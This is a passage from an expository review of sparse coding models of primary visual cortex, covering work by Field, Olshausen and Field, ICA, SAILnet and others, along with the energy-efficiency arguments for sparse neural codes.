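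L1 is nevertheless useful for finding a sparse code. L0 does not change as a coefficient shrinks until the coefficient reaches exactly zero, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust the coefficient, and the only sure way to minimise L0 is to try every combination of elements. L1 falls steadily as a coefficient shrinks, and fast methods exist for minimising it. L1 does not depend on how the total is divided among the coefficients, but this matters less when they also have to rebuild the input. For example, the patch (5, 9, 9, 5) equalled both 7A − 2C + 2D and 5A + 4E in the overcomplete dictionary described earlier. The first sum has an L1 of 11 and the second has an L1 of 9, so L1 favours the sum with fewer elements. It still does if we first scale all the elements to the same length. However, minimising L1 does not always give the sum with the fewest elements.

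### Field's compact and sparse-distributed codes

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, asked which receptive fields would represent the most information about natural scenes with the fewest active units. He argued that the answer depends on the images. An image of a few scattered dots needs few active units if each unit stands for a pixel, but nearly all of them if each unit stands for a sine wave that spans the image. An image made of ten such waves would have only 10 nonzero wave coefficients out of 65,536, but most of its pixels would be nonzero.

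Natural scenes are somewhere in between, and so are simple cells, which respond to a limited range of places and spatial frequencies. The narrower the band of frequencies a filter responds to, the larger the area it has to cover. Field built a family of model codes that span this trade-off. The filters within each code came in many sizes and orientations but had the same bandwidth in octaves (one octave is a doubling of frequency). Every code had as many filters as there were pixels.

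Field applied these codes to six photographs from England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads, and measured how much of the variance in the responses came from the most active 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of filters. With one possible exception, this share was highest for bandwidths between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, which agrees well with recordings from simple cells. The strongest responses were also largest relative to the average at around one octave, which would help noisy neurons. Field wrote that six images could not prove anything, and that he wanted to show it was possible to relate cortical cells to the statistics of the environment.

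The best of these codes moved redundancy without reducing it, as the "differ" unit did in the two-pixel example. Field described his filters as converting the dependence between pixels into an uneven distribution of responses for single units.

Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted sparse codes with compact codes. A compact code uses as few units as possible while allowing a small error. The standard way to find one is principal components analysis, which finds the pattern along which the inputs vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. For images whose statistics are the same at every position, the principal components are sine waves. Because the power of natural scenes falls steeply with frequency, a few coarse waves account for most of the variance, and the code can drop the rest. The same few units then carry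 most of the signal for every image.

A sparse-distributed code keeps all its units. They are all equally likely to respond over the whole class of images, but few respond to any one image, as in Code A. Natural scenes make this even division possible because their power falls as 1/f², which gives each octave roughly the same energy, so filters with a constant bandwidth in octaves have roughly equal variance. A later measure called dispersal captures the contrast with compact codes. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* describes dividing the standard deviation of each filter's responses by the largest one and sorting the results. In a compact code a few values are near 1 and the others near 0, while in a distributed code many are high.

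Field proposed the kurtosis of a code's responses as the signature of sparseness. He measured it with 55 calibrated natural scenes, a much larger sample than the six photographs, and found that it peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. But high kurtosis does not guarantee that few units respond to each image. Among model codes for natural images, principal components have the highest population sparseness, while filters shaped like simple cells have fairly low population sparseness despite their high lifetime kurtosis. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* also warns that lifetime sparseness is a poor guide to how a population encodes images. Principal components score well, like code B, because the same units are active every time. Field's definition excludes them because it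 requires all units to be active equally often, a condition that high kurtosis alone does not ensure.

### Why phase matters

Any image is a sum of sine waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The power spectrum records only the amplitudes, and it contains the same information as the correlations between pairs of pixels. According to Field, the structure that makes sparse coding possible is in the phases.

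A one-dimensional edge shows why:

$$\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$$

All of these waves rise through zero at x = 0. Together they form a sharp step there and cancel to a flat line on either side. If we shift each wave by a random distance, the power spectrum stays the same, but the edge disappears and leaves irregular ripples. Doing this to a photograph produces something like a picture of clouds. Any filter's response to this new image is a sum of many waves with unrelated phases, so it is close to normally distributed and its kurtosis is near zero, whatever the filter's bandwidth. The peak that Field found therefore could not come from the power spectrum.

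Simoncelli and Olshausen give a geometric version of this argument. Suppose two independent causes are each absent 90% of the time and otherwise equal to +1 or −1. Two units that each follow one cause have a kurtosis of 7. Two units that instead respond to the sum and the difference of the causes, divided by √2, have the same variance and are also uncorrelated, so correlations cannot distinguish the two pairs. But the second pair has a kurtosis of only 3.5. In this case, looking for the highest kurtosis recovers the original causes, which principal components analysis cannot do.

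### Do heavy tails reveal a goal?

Even very simple filters give heavy-tailed responses to natural images. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, photographed woods in New Jersey and applied a two-by-two-pixel filter. The distribution of its outputs was close to exponential over a nearly ten-thousand-fold range of probabilities, with far heavier tails than a normal distribution. They report that almost any local linear filter that does not respond to uniform light gives this result.

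A distribution with many values near zero and a few extreme ones can arise from mixing regions of low and high variance. The sound amplitudes in five minutes of "The Blue Danube" have nearly this kind of distribution, because quiet passages supply many values near zero and loud passages supply the extremes. Images similarly have low-contrast regions, such as sky, and high-contrast regions, such as foliage. If half of an image gives normally distributed responses with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half gives normal responses with a standard deviation of 5, the kurtosis of all the responses together is about 2.6, although it is zero within each half. When Ruderman and Bialek subtracted the local mean from each point and divided by the local standard deviation, the distribution became nearly normal.

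For filters that do not respond to uniform light, variation in local contrast is enough to predict the output distribution well, including its kurtosis, so heavy tails are weaker evidence that sparse coding is a goal. Filters chosen purely for the highest kurtosis also look wrong. Centre–surround filters would shrink to the smallest possible size, with a surround hardly wider than the centre, and oriented filters would all be vertical. The filter with the highest kurtosis would subtract one pixel from its neighbour, which gives the worst signal-to-noise ratio. Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado's *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images* similarly shows that when a popular algorithm maximises kurtosis on natural images, all the filters it finds pass only fine detail, which makes their outputs sparse.

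A related objection is that units can end up with high kurtosis without being trained for it. When units are trained on natural images to make their responses depart from a normal distribution in any way, whether flatter or more peaked, most still develop localized, oriented, bandpass receptive fields. Nearly all have highly kurtotic responses, including the minority with spread-out, weakly oriented fields. The high kurtosis could therefore come from the images and appear with any reasonable set of filters. Some of the spread-out fields may be an artefact of the training, which forced all the fields to be orthogonal to one another.

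High kurtosis in a neuron's recorded responses is weak evidence about what the neuron is for, since a filter chosen almost at random would show it too. Field, however, compared filters on the same scenes and found that kurtosis peaks near the bandwidths of cortical cells. Contrast variation that raises the kurtosis of every filter could explain this peak only if it affected some bandwidths more than others.

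Variation in local contrast also partly reflects rare features. On a smooth wall with one crack, local contrast is high at the crack and close to zero elsewhere. Dividing by local contrast makes the responses more alike, but it moves the information about the crack's location into the divisor. Simoncelli and Olshausen explain that whether responses should be normally distributed depends on what limits the neuron. A normal distribution carries the most information if the variance of the responses is fixed, while an exponential distribution, which is sparser, carries the most if the average firing rate is fixed.

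The experiment with units optimized for any departure from normality is harder to answer. If natural images depart from normality mainly in having heavy tails, then optimizing for any departure produces nearly the same receptive fields as optimizing for sparseness, and we cannot tell from the fields which of the two the cortex does. But this does not undermine Field's claim that such fields suit natural scenes, because that claim does not depend on how the cortex came to have them.

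The filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels is a problem only if kurtosis is the whole goal. Foldiak and Endres also require that the input can be reconstructed from the code. This excludes a population of identical pixel-difference units, although it would not exclude a complete set of filters for fine detail. A limit on noise counts against such filters, because natural images have the least power in fine detail. Olshausen and Field's 1996 model also has to reconstruct each image patch accurately while keeping its coefficients sparse.

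## Learning a sparse code from natural images

Field designed his filters by hand and then measured how sparsely they responded to natural scenes. In 1996 Olshausen and Field instead started with a dictionary of random patterns and let a learning algorithm adjust them on photographs, requiring only that the code be accurate and sparse. The algorithm produced a complete set of localized, oriented and bandpass receptive fields, like those of simple cells. Earlier algorithms had produced some fields of this kind, but never a complete set.

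### The cost function

The model uses the weighted sum introduced earlier and scores any choice of elements and coefficients with a cost:

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second term, the sparsity penalty, increases with the size of each coefficient. The constant σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, and λ sets how much accuracy the model gives up for sparseness.

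Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S and got similar results with all three. Each function penalizes one large coefficient less than several smaller ones with the same sum of squares. For example, the coefficients (2, 2) and (2.83, 0) both have squares that add up to 8. With log(1 + x²), the penalty is 3.22 for the first pair and 2.20 for the second. With |x|, which makes the penalty the L1 measure, it is 4 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

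### Why the penalty makes units compete

The smallest example is a one-pixel patch of brightness y = 2 and a dictionary of two elements with values 1 and 1.3. The reconstruction is y = x₁ + 1.3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the coefficients. Infinitely many pairs (x₁, x₂) give exactly 2, including (2, 0), (0.7, 1) and (0, 20/13).

| x₁, x₂ | Sum of sizes (L1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
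| 0.74, 0.97 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| 0, 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.37 |

The L1 penalty is lowest for (0, 1.54), which uses only the second element. Each unit of x₂ replaces 1.3 units of x₁, so moving activity from the first coefficient to the second always lowers the penalty. A penalty on the squares is lowest for the mixture in the middle row, so it spreads activity over both coefficients and does not produce a sparse code.

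Minimizing the full cost also leaves some error. With λ = 0.34 and σ = 1, the best solution is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.44, which gives a reconstruction of 1.87 and an error of 0.13. Raising x₁ would reduce the squared error by at most 0.26 per unit of increase but increase the sparsity penalty by 0.34, so x₁ stays at zero. Without the second element, x₁ would be 1.83. A unit is therefore active only when it accounts for something the other active units do not. The second element is used here because it is larger, but in a dictionary for real patches, the element used is usually the one whose pattern fits the patch best.

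### Finding the coefficients, then changing the dictionary

The algorithm works at two speeds. For each patch it keeps the dictionary fixed and changes the coefficients until the cost stops falling. Apart from constant factors, they follow

$$\dot a_i = b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where ȧᵢ is the rate at which the coefficient changes. The input bᵢ is the match between element i and the patch, found by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Cᵢⱼ is the match between elements i and j, calculated in the same way, so an active unit inhibits the units whose elements resemble its own. The last term pushes each coefficient towards zero. In the one-pixel example, the first unit has an input of 2, but the second unit subtracts 1.3 × 1.44 = 1.87 from it, and the remaining 0.13 is too little to overcome the penalty.

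The dictionary changes much more slowly. Once the coefficients have settled, there is a leftover error, the difference between the patch I and its reconstruction Î. Each element shifts slightly towards this leftover, in proportion to its own coefficient:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y)=\eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle$$

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote an average over many patches, and η is a small learning rate. For example, the patch (5, 9, 10, 5) can be approximated with the four-pixel elements A = (1, 1, 1, 1) and E = (0, 1, 1, 0). If the penalty keeps all other elements silent and barely shrinks the coefficients of these two, the best reconstruction is 5A + 4.5E = (5, 9.5, 9.5, 5), and the leftover is (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0). With η = 0.01, E becomes roughly (0, 0.98, 1.02, 0). A shifts in the same direction, and the silent elements do not change. E gradually takes on this shape if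 bright bars in the training images are usually brighter on the right, but the changes cancel out if the bars are brighter on the left equally often.

The model could lower its penalty without coding the images any better by doubling every element and halving every coefficient. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each element during training so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

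### What the algorithm found

They first tested the algorithm on three artificial sets of images whose hidden elements they knew. Images in the first set were made of a few bright pixels, each switched on independently. Those in the second were made of a few gratings, which are striped patterns that fill the whole patch. Those in the third were made of a few overlapping Gabor functions, which are stripes that fade out from the centre under a bell-shaped window. Starting from random patterns, the algorithm recovered the hidden elements in all three cases. This matters for interpreting what followed, because finding gratings in images made of gratings shows that the method does not produce localized, oriented patterns regardless of its input.

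For their main experiment, Olshausen and Field (1996) used ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They whitened the photographs, because the squared error would otherwise depend mostly on coarse patterns, and filtered out the finest detail to avoid artefacts of the square pixel grid. They then trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16 × 16 pixel patches, updating it after every 100 patches. The dictionary became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

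Nearly all the elements became localized, except for the coarsest ones. They were also oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. On average, an element had a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. For simple cells, the bandwidth is about 1.5 octaves and the ratio of length to width is about 2.

Olshausen and Field compared this dictionary with the random one it started from. Training lowered the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised the kurtosis from 7 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The kurtosis was already 7 before training because the penalty makes coefficients heavy-tailed even when the elements fit the images badly.

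Principal components analysis did much worse. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8 × 8 patches, most of the 64 components filled the whole patch and resembled no known cortical receptive field. A few of the coarsest looked oriented, but images with the same power spectrum and random phases gave components that looked identical, so the orientation did not come from edges. Their companion paper of the same year demonstrated the problem with a drawing of squiggly lines. They generated new images that matched the drawing only in the statistics of pairs of pixels, and the lines disappeared. When they matched the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels, the new images had local oriented strokes like the original.

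In the abstract of their 1996 paper, Olshausen and Field call the learned code "more efficient" for later stages of processing because its outputs are more independent of one another, not because it uses less energy or fewer units. The claim relies on Barlow's link between lower unit entropies and greater independence. A drop of 0.6 bits in each of 192 coefficients comes to about 115 bits per patch. Olshausen and Field inferred the greater independence from these entropies and did not measure it directly, and the inference holds only as far as both dictionaries preserve the same information.

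### The penalty as a statement about causes

George Harpur pointed out to Olshausen and Field that the same cost function follows from probability theory. Suppose that each patch is a weighted sum of elements plus normally distributed noise with variance s², and that the coefficients are independent, each with a probability proportional to exp(−βS(aᵢ/σ)). By Bayes' rule, the probability of the coefficients given the patch is proportional to the probability of the patch given the coefficients, multiplied by the prior probability of the coefficients:

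$$P(a\mid I)\;\propto\;P(I\mid a)\,P(a)$$

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2s² gives E, with λ = 2s²β. The coefficients that minimize E are therefore the most probable causes of the patch.

On this reading, the penalty expresses an assumption about how often causes of each strength occur. The penalty |x| corresponds to a two-sided exponential distribution, and log(1 + x²) to the Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails. The third form corresponds to no standard distribution. A normal distribution would give the squared penalty, which spread the activity over both units in the one-pixel example. The formula for λ also makes the penalty heavier for noisier images, because more of their detail is likely to be noise, which the code should not use coefficients to reproduce.

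### More elements than dimensions

The cost function does not limit the size of the dictionary. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, asked what an overcomplete code would imply for V1. Such a code can describe a patch exactly in many ways, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used, so the units no longer behave like simple filters.

A filter shaped like the element C = (1, −1, 0, 0) would respond to the patch (5, 9, 9, 5) with 5 − 9 = −4, and one shaped like D = (0, 0, 1, −1) would respond with 9 − 5 = 4. But the sparse description of the patch is 5A + 4E, in which the coefficients of C and D are both zero. If E were not in the dictionary, C and D would be active. A unit's response thus depends on how well its own element matches the image and on which other units can describe the same part of it. Olshausen and Field suggested that this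 could explain the weak nonlinearities in the responses of simple cells, and it led them to predict particular interactions between neurons when an animal looks at natural images.

Lewicki and Sejnowski also gave a statistical justification for overcomplete dictionaries, arguing that the extra elements allow a better approximation of the data's distribution. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, they treated the dictionary as a probabilistic model of the data, with a two-sided exponential prior, and derived a learning algorithm from it.

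### Independent component analysis

Another group reached similar receptive fields from Barlow's idea of a factorial code. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, also assumed that a patch is a weighted sum of elements, but with exactly as many elements as pixels and no noise. The coefficients then need no search. If x is the patch written as a list of pixels and A is the matrix of elements, a matrix of filters W, the inverse of A, recovers the causes u in one step:

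$$\mathbf x = A\,\mathbf s,\qquad \mathbf u = W\mathbf x$$

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the search for a W that makes the outputs u statistically independent. As in the retina, removing correlations alone would leave many possible solutions. Bell and Sejnowski passed each output through an S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and adjusted W to raise the joint entropy of the results. The joint entropy is highest when every output uses its range evenly, like Laughlin's fly cells, and no output helps to predict another. Their learning rule was

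$$\Delta W \propto \big[\mathbf 1 + (1-2\mathbf y)\,\mathbf u^{T}\big]\,W$$

On average, the changes stop when each output is uncorrelated with the squashed version of every other output. Because the squashing is nonlinear, this condition depends on more than the pairwise correlations that principal component analysis uses.

Bell and Sejnowski used independent component analysis (ICA) to train 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. The filters became localized and mostly oriented, and their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for the principal components of the same images and 4.5 for centre–surround whitening filters. All three sets remove pairwise correlations, so the higher kurtosis of the ICA filters must come from structure that those correlations do not capture.

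The two learned codes also differed. The ICA filters were mostly very fine, and the corresponding elements spread over the whole patch. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the elements became localized, came in several scales, and looked much like those of the sparse coding model, so part of the difference came from how each group had prepared its images. ICA of this kind also cannot use an overcomplete dictionary, and it has to represent every direction in the data, whereas the sparse coding model can ignore directions in which the images hardly vary.

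### Comparisons with recorded cells

Visual resemblance is a weak test, and within a few years researchers were comparing the models with measurements. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, trained ICA on a large set of natural images and compared the filters with simple cells in macaque monkeys. The distributions of length, aspect ratio, orientation bandwidth, and spatial-frequency bandwidth matched well. The preferred spatial frequencies did not, because almost all the ICA filters were close to the finest scale the pixels allowed, whereas simple cells cover a much wider range.

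Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, found a more serious mismatch. He showed anaesthetised macaques rapid sequences of gratings with varying orientation, spacing and position, and worked out each cell's field from the gratings that preceded its impulses. After discarding 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes might have moved, he had 70 fields. He fitted a Gabor function to each one and described its shape by two numbers:

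$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f$$

Here f is the frequency of the stripes, and σₓ and σᵧ are the sizes of the bell-shaped window across and along the stripes. The first number, nₓ, measures how many stripes fit into the field. A field with both numbers near zero is a round blob with almost no preference for orientation, and a field with a large nₓ has several alternating bands.

The macaque fields ranged from blobs to elongated fields with a few bands. Both ICA and sparse coding gave fields with too many bands, and neither gave a significant number of blobs, which are common in macaque V1. The ICA fields were also nearly all the same shape, apart from their position, orientation and size. Sparse coding did better on one point, since its fields, like those of the sharply tuned macaque cells, tended to have a bright band beside a dark one rather than a central band with matching flanks.

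Ringach thought it would be premature to reject the theories because of this. Their predictions depend on the choice of images, the filtering, and the details of the algorithm, and nobody had explored these dependencies thoroughly. But he also raised the possibility that the purpose of simple cells is not to represent the whole image, or that squared error is the wrong way to judge a reconstruction. He published his measurements so that others could use them as a benchmark.

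### Two repairs

Rehn and Sommer used that benchmark in a model they called the sparse-set coding network. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) write in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* that it minimises the number of active units (the L0 measure), whereas the 1996 model minimises their average activity. With a dictionary three times overcomplete, it learned blobs, Gabor-like fields and elongated edge detectors in good quantitative agreement with the recordings. Rehn and Sommer attribute this to each patch activating so few units that each field is shaped by a small and closely selected sample of patches. They chose the penalty strength that best matched the monkey data, so the agreement is partly a fit, but the 1996 model produced no blobs when they tuned it in the same way.

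The variety of shapes may depend on the number of units as well as the penalty. Zylberberg and colleagues mention that an L1 penalty also gives the same variety, at least to the eye, if there are four times as many units as pixels.

Zylberberg and colleagues questioned whether a brain could learn such a code. In the learning rule of the 1996 model, the change in a connection depends on the reconstruction error, which depends on the activity and connections of every other unit. Olshausen and Field had called their rule local because a network could feed its outputs back to form a reconstruction and learn from the difference between the input and that reconstruction. Zylberberg and colleagues thought individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, were unlikely to have access to this information.

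Their network, SAILnet, uses units that fire impulses. Each unit accumulates charge from the image, leaks some of it, fires when the charge reaches a threshold, and starts again from its resting level. If nᵢ is the number of impulses that unit i fires for a patch and Xₖ is the brightness of pixel k, then learning follows three rules:

$$\Delta Q_{ik}=\beta\,n_i\,(X_k-n_iQ_{ik})$$

$$\Delta W_{im}=\alpha\,(n_in_m-p^2)$$

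$$\Delta\theta_i=\gamma\,(n_i-p)$$

Q holds the connections from pixels to units, and its rule moves an active unit's connections towards the patch that activated it. W holds the inhibition between units, which grows when two units fire together more often than expected by chance. A unit's threshold θ rises when the unit fires more than the target of p impulses per patch and falls when it fires less. α, β and γ are learning rates. Every rule uses only information available at the connection or in the unit.

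These rules approximate the non-local one because the code is sparse and its units are uncorrelated. The non-local rule for unit i contains a term for each other unit j, weighted by the product nᵢnⱼ. If the units are uncorrelated, this product averages p², which is 0.0025 at the target of p = 0.05 that Zylberberg and colleagues used, whereas the term for unit i itself has a weight of at least 0.05. Because there are many small terms, dropping them is safe only if they largely cancel out. Sparseness therefore also makes a simple learning rule nearly as good as a complicated one, a benefit that the original argument did not include.

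With 1,536 units, six times the number of pixels in its 16 × 16 patches, SAILnet described a patch with about 75 impulses on average. Its fields covered the same range of shapes as those of the macaque cells, including blobs. This comparison used 299 model fields and only 116 of 250 macaque fields, because fitting failed on the others. It mainly shows that SAILnet can produce every observed shape, not that each shape is as common in the model as in the monkey. The model also predicts that inhibition is strongest between cells with overlapping fields. SAILnet learned this pattern, whereas it is true by definition in the 1996 model, where Cᵢⱼ is the overlap. Physiologists would find this prediction hard to test, because the inhibition between such cells passes through other neurons.

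### Abnormal rearing and effects from outside the field

Researchers can test sparse coding against data from cats raised with unusual visual experience by changing the models' input images. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, gave their models image patches for both eyes, filtered to imitate six rearing conditions that experimenters had already studied.

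| Rearing condition | Main change in cat V1 |
|---|---|
| Stripes of one orientation for both eyes | More cells prefer that orientation, and more respond to both eyes |
| Horizontal stripes for one eye, vertical for the other | Each eye's cells favour what that eye saw, and fewer respond to both |
| One eye covered | Almost all cells respond only to the open eye |
| Eyes covered in turn | Both eyes have cells, but few cells respond to both |
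| One eye covered, with brief use of both | The covered eye recovers its cells, but few respond to both |
| Misaligned eyes | Few cells respond to both eyes, and orientations are normal |

The three learning methods tested were ICA, a related model called a product of experts, and k-means clustering, which groups patches around typical examples. All three reproduced the changes in every condition. Under alternating cover, for example, the two eyes never see anything at the same time, so nothing in the images links a pattern in one eye with a pattern in the other, and the models learn separate elements for each eye.

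This is stronger evidence than the match for normal images, because the models had to predict how fields change. But the results of stripe-rearing experiments differ on the size of the effect, with some early studies finding none, and most comparisons could only be qualitative. Oriented fields also exist before an animal opens its eyes, and in animals raised in the dark, so learning from natural scenes cannot be the whole explanation. Hunt and colleagues proposed a more demanding experiment, in which animals would grow up seeing random noise that is sparser than natural scenes. The models predict that these animals would develop tiny, highly localized fields, unlike those of normal simple cells, even if they also saw some natural images.

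Competition between units also produces effects that a cell's receptive field does not predict. Some V1 cells respond to a short bar but respond less as the bar extends beyond their field, an effect called end-stopping. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, found the same behaviour in a sparse coding network trained on natural scenes. In the network, a unit with a short field describes a short bar best. Once the bar is long enough, units with other fields describe it better and suppress the first unit.

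Zhu and Rozell repeated many published experiments on 72 units of their network. Besides end-stopping, they found suppression by large gratings, suppression by a second grating at another orientation, and orientation preferences that stay the same as contrast changes. As in recordings from cats, most units showed little suppression from the surround and a few showed a lot. Training had not rewarded any of these effects, and a single set of parameters produced them all. At low contrast, however, a unit's preferred grating size grew by a factor of only 1.16 on average, less than physiologists usually report. To match studies that found unusually widespread suppression, Zhu and Rozell had to change the parameters to make the code sparser.

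### Does the match single out sparseness?

Many objectives lead to fields like those of simple cells. ICA optimizes for independence, and k-means for a good set of typical patches. Bell and Sejnowski list others, including a learning rule that favors responses with several distinct peaks, which gave oriented and somewhat localized fields, and a method that trains each unit to be hard to predict from the others. Training units for any departure from a normal distribution, as described in the previous section, also produces such fields. A localized, oriented, bandpass field is therefore poor evidence for any one of these objectives over the others.

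Some of these rivals are more similar than they look. Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm searches for independent causes, but its S-shaped curve implicitly assumes that those causes have heavy-tailed distributions, so it also favors sparseness. Olshausen and Field had conjectured in 1996 that a code chosen for independence would be sparse. The two objectives would differ on images whose causes are independent but common, such as a cause that is present half of the time. Natural images seem to contain few such causes. Bell and Sejnowski note that versions of ICA that do not assume heavy tails find a few components with low kurtosis, but most are still heavy-tailed.

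The variety of receptive field shapes in macaque V1 is a more selective test, and both the first sparse coding model and ICA failed it. But the models that passed have more units as well as stricter limits on how many can be active, so the stricter limits alone may not explain their success. The surround effects are also a selective test, because a fixed set of linear filters cannot produce them. They are evidence that V1 units compete to describe the image, which a sparse code requires. But other theories also include competition, and Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that a model with a different objective had already reproduced nearly all of these effects.

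## Energy, memory and learning: the senses in which sparse codes are efficient

Olshausen and Field called their learned code "more efficient", meaning that its outputs depended less on one another. Advocates of sparse codes also use the word for saving energy, storing more patterns in a memory and making learning easier. These are separate claims, and the evidence for each is different. Sparse codes are also inefficient in one respect, because a unit that is seldom active carries little information.

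### Information per unit

An on/off unit that is active for a fraction p of inputs carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, by Barlow's capacity formula. The table shows how many independent units a code needs to carry 100 bits.

| Fraction active | Bits per unit | Units needed | Active units on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 213 | 21 |
| 3% | 0.19 | 514 | 15 |
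| 1% | 0.08 | 1,238 | 12 |

To carry the same information, a sparser code needs fewer active units but many more silent ones, and each further reduction in active units requires a larger increase in silent ones. Going from 3% to 1% active saves three active units and adds more than 700 silent ones. Homann, Kim and colleagues point out in *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* that with a fixed number of units, a very sparse code carries very little information. Sparse codes can therefore save energy only where silent units use little of it.

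### How much redundancy oriented filters remove

A code could also save bits by removing redundancy, as Barlow first proposed. If this is why simple cells have oriented fields, oriented filters should remove much more redundancy than filters that only decorrelate the pixels. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, tested this on about 40,000 patches from colour photographs. An earlier study of the same photographs had reported that ICA outperformed principal components by more than 100%.

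They compared the oriented ICA filters with principal components, centre–surround whitening filters, and random filters that only decorrelate the pixels. Their main measure was the sum of the unit entropies minus the entropy of the whole pattern, which is the dependence part of Atick's redundancy. Because the entropy of a whole image patch is very hard to estimate, they scaled the filter sets so that this entropy was the same for each and only the unit entropies had to be compared.

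On grey images, the random filters removed 3.13 bits per dimension compared with raw pixels. ICA removed only another 0.08 bits, a gain of 2.4%. On colour images the gain was 3.2%, and larger patches gave similar results. *Factorial coding of natural images* (Bethge, 2006) had earlier put the extra gain from ICA at less than 2%.

Eichhorn and colleagues also rounded the filter outputs and measured how many bits each code needed for a given reconstruction error. Principal components did best, using up to one bit less per coefficient than ICA. The components are at right angles to one another, which keeps the rounding errors small in the rebuilt image.

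The shape of the filters seems to matter little. A two-parameter model, which assumes that the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall contrast, improved on the random filters by 0.29 bits per dimension for grey images, while ICA improved on them by 0.09. This agrees with Ruderman and Bialek's finding that variation in local contrast accounts for much of the heavy tails in filter responses. Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that contrast gain control, which scales a unit's response according to the strength of nearby activity, can remove a significant amount of redundancy.

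Lewicki and Olshausen reported gains of 15% to 20% for learned codes, but they tested them on images whose filtering had already removed much of the pairwise correlation. Olshausen and Field also used whitened photographs when they measured a fall of 0.6 bits per coefficient in the 1996 sparse coding model, so the same caution applies to that result.

These results are evidence against redundancy reduction as the reason for oriented receptive fields, but they do not cover every sparse code. Eichhorn and colleagues tested linear codes with as many filters as pixels, not overcomplete codes whose units compete. They also accept that structure that accounts for few bits can matter a great deal to a viewer, as it does in textures.

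### The cheapest code when activity costs energy

Barlow's argument for saving impulses left out the energy needed to keep a silent neuron alive. Levy and Baxter included it in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996), where they looked for the code that carries the most information for the energy it uses. They concluded that this is generally not the code with the largest capacity.

For on/off units the calculation is short. Let a silent unit cost 1 and an active unit cost r. The average cost of a unit is then 1 + (r − 1)p, and the quantity to maximize is

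$$\frac{H(p)}{1+(r-1)p}$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[1+(r-1)p\big]=(r-1)\,H(p)$$

Writing out H(p) and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves r log₂(1 − p) = log₂ p, or

$$(1-p)^r=p$$

| Cost of an active unit (r) | Best fraction active | Bits per unit of energy, relative to a half-active code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 1.4 |
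| 100 | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 3.8 |

If an active unit uses no more energy than a silent one, the best code is dense, with half its units active. If an active unit uses 100 times as much energy, the best code has about 3% of its units active and carries two and a half times as much information for the same energy as the half-active code. The optimum is quite flat, however: at the same energy ratio, a code with 1% of its units active carries 83% as much information per unit of energy as the best code, and a code with 10% active carries 88%. The argument therefore supports sparse codes over dense ones, but it doesn't determine how sparse a code should be.

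### What an impulse costs

The value of r in a real brain depends on how much energy an impulse uses. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Cells get this energy from the molecule ATP. Neurons use much of it to pump out ions that flow in during impulses and the synaptic currents that impulses cause in other neurons, and that flow in more slowly at rest.

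In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated that in rodents, impulses use 47% of the energy spent on signalling, the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons use 34%, and resting potentials (the voltage a neuron maintains while silent) use 13%. From this they predicted that the cortex uses distributed codes with at most 15% of neurons active at once.

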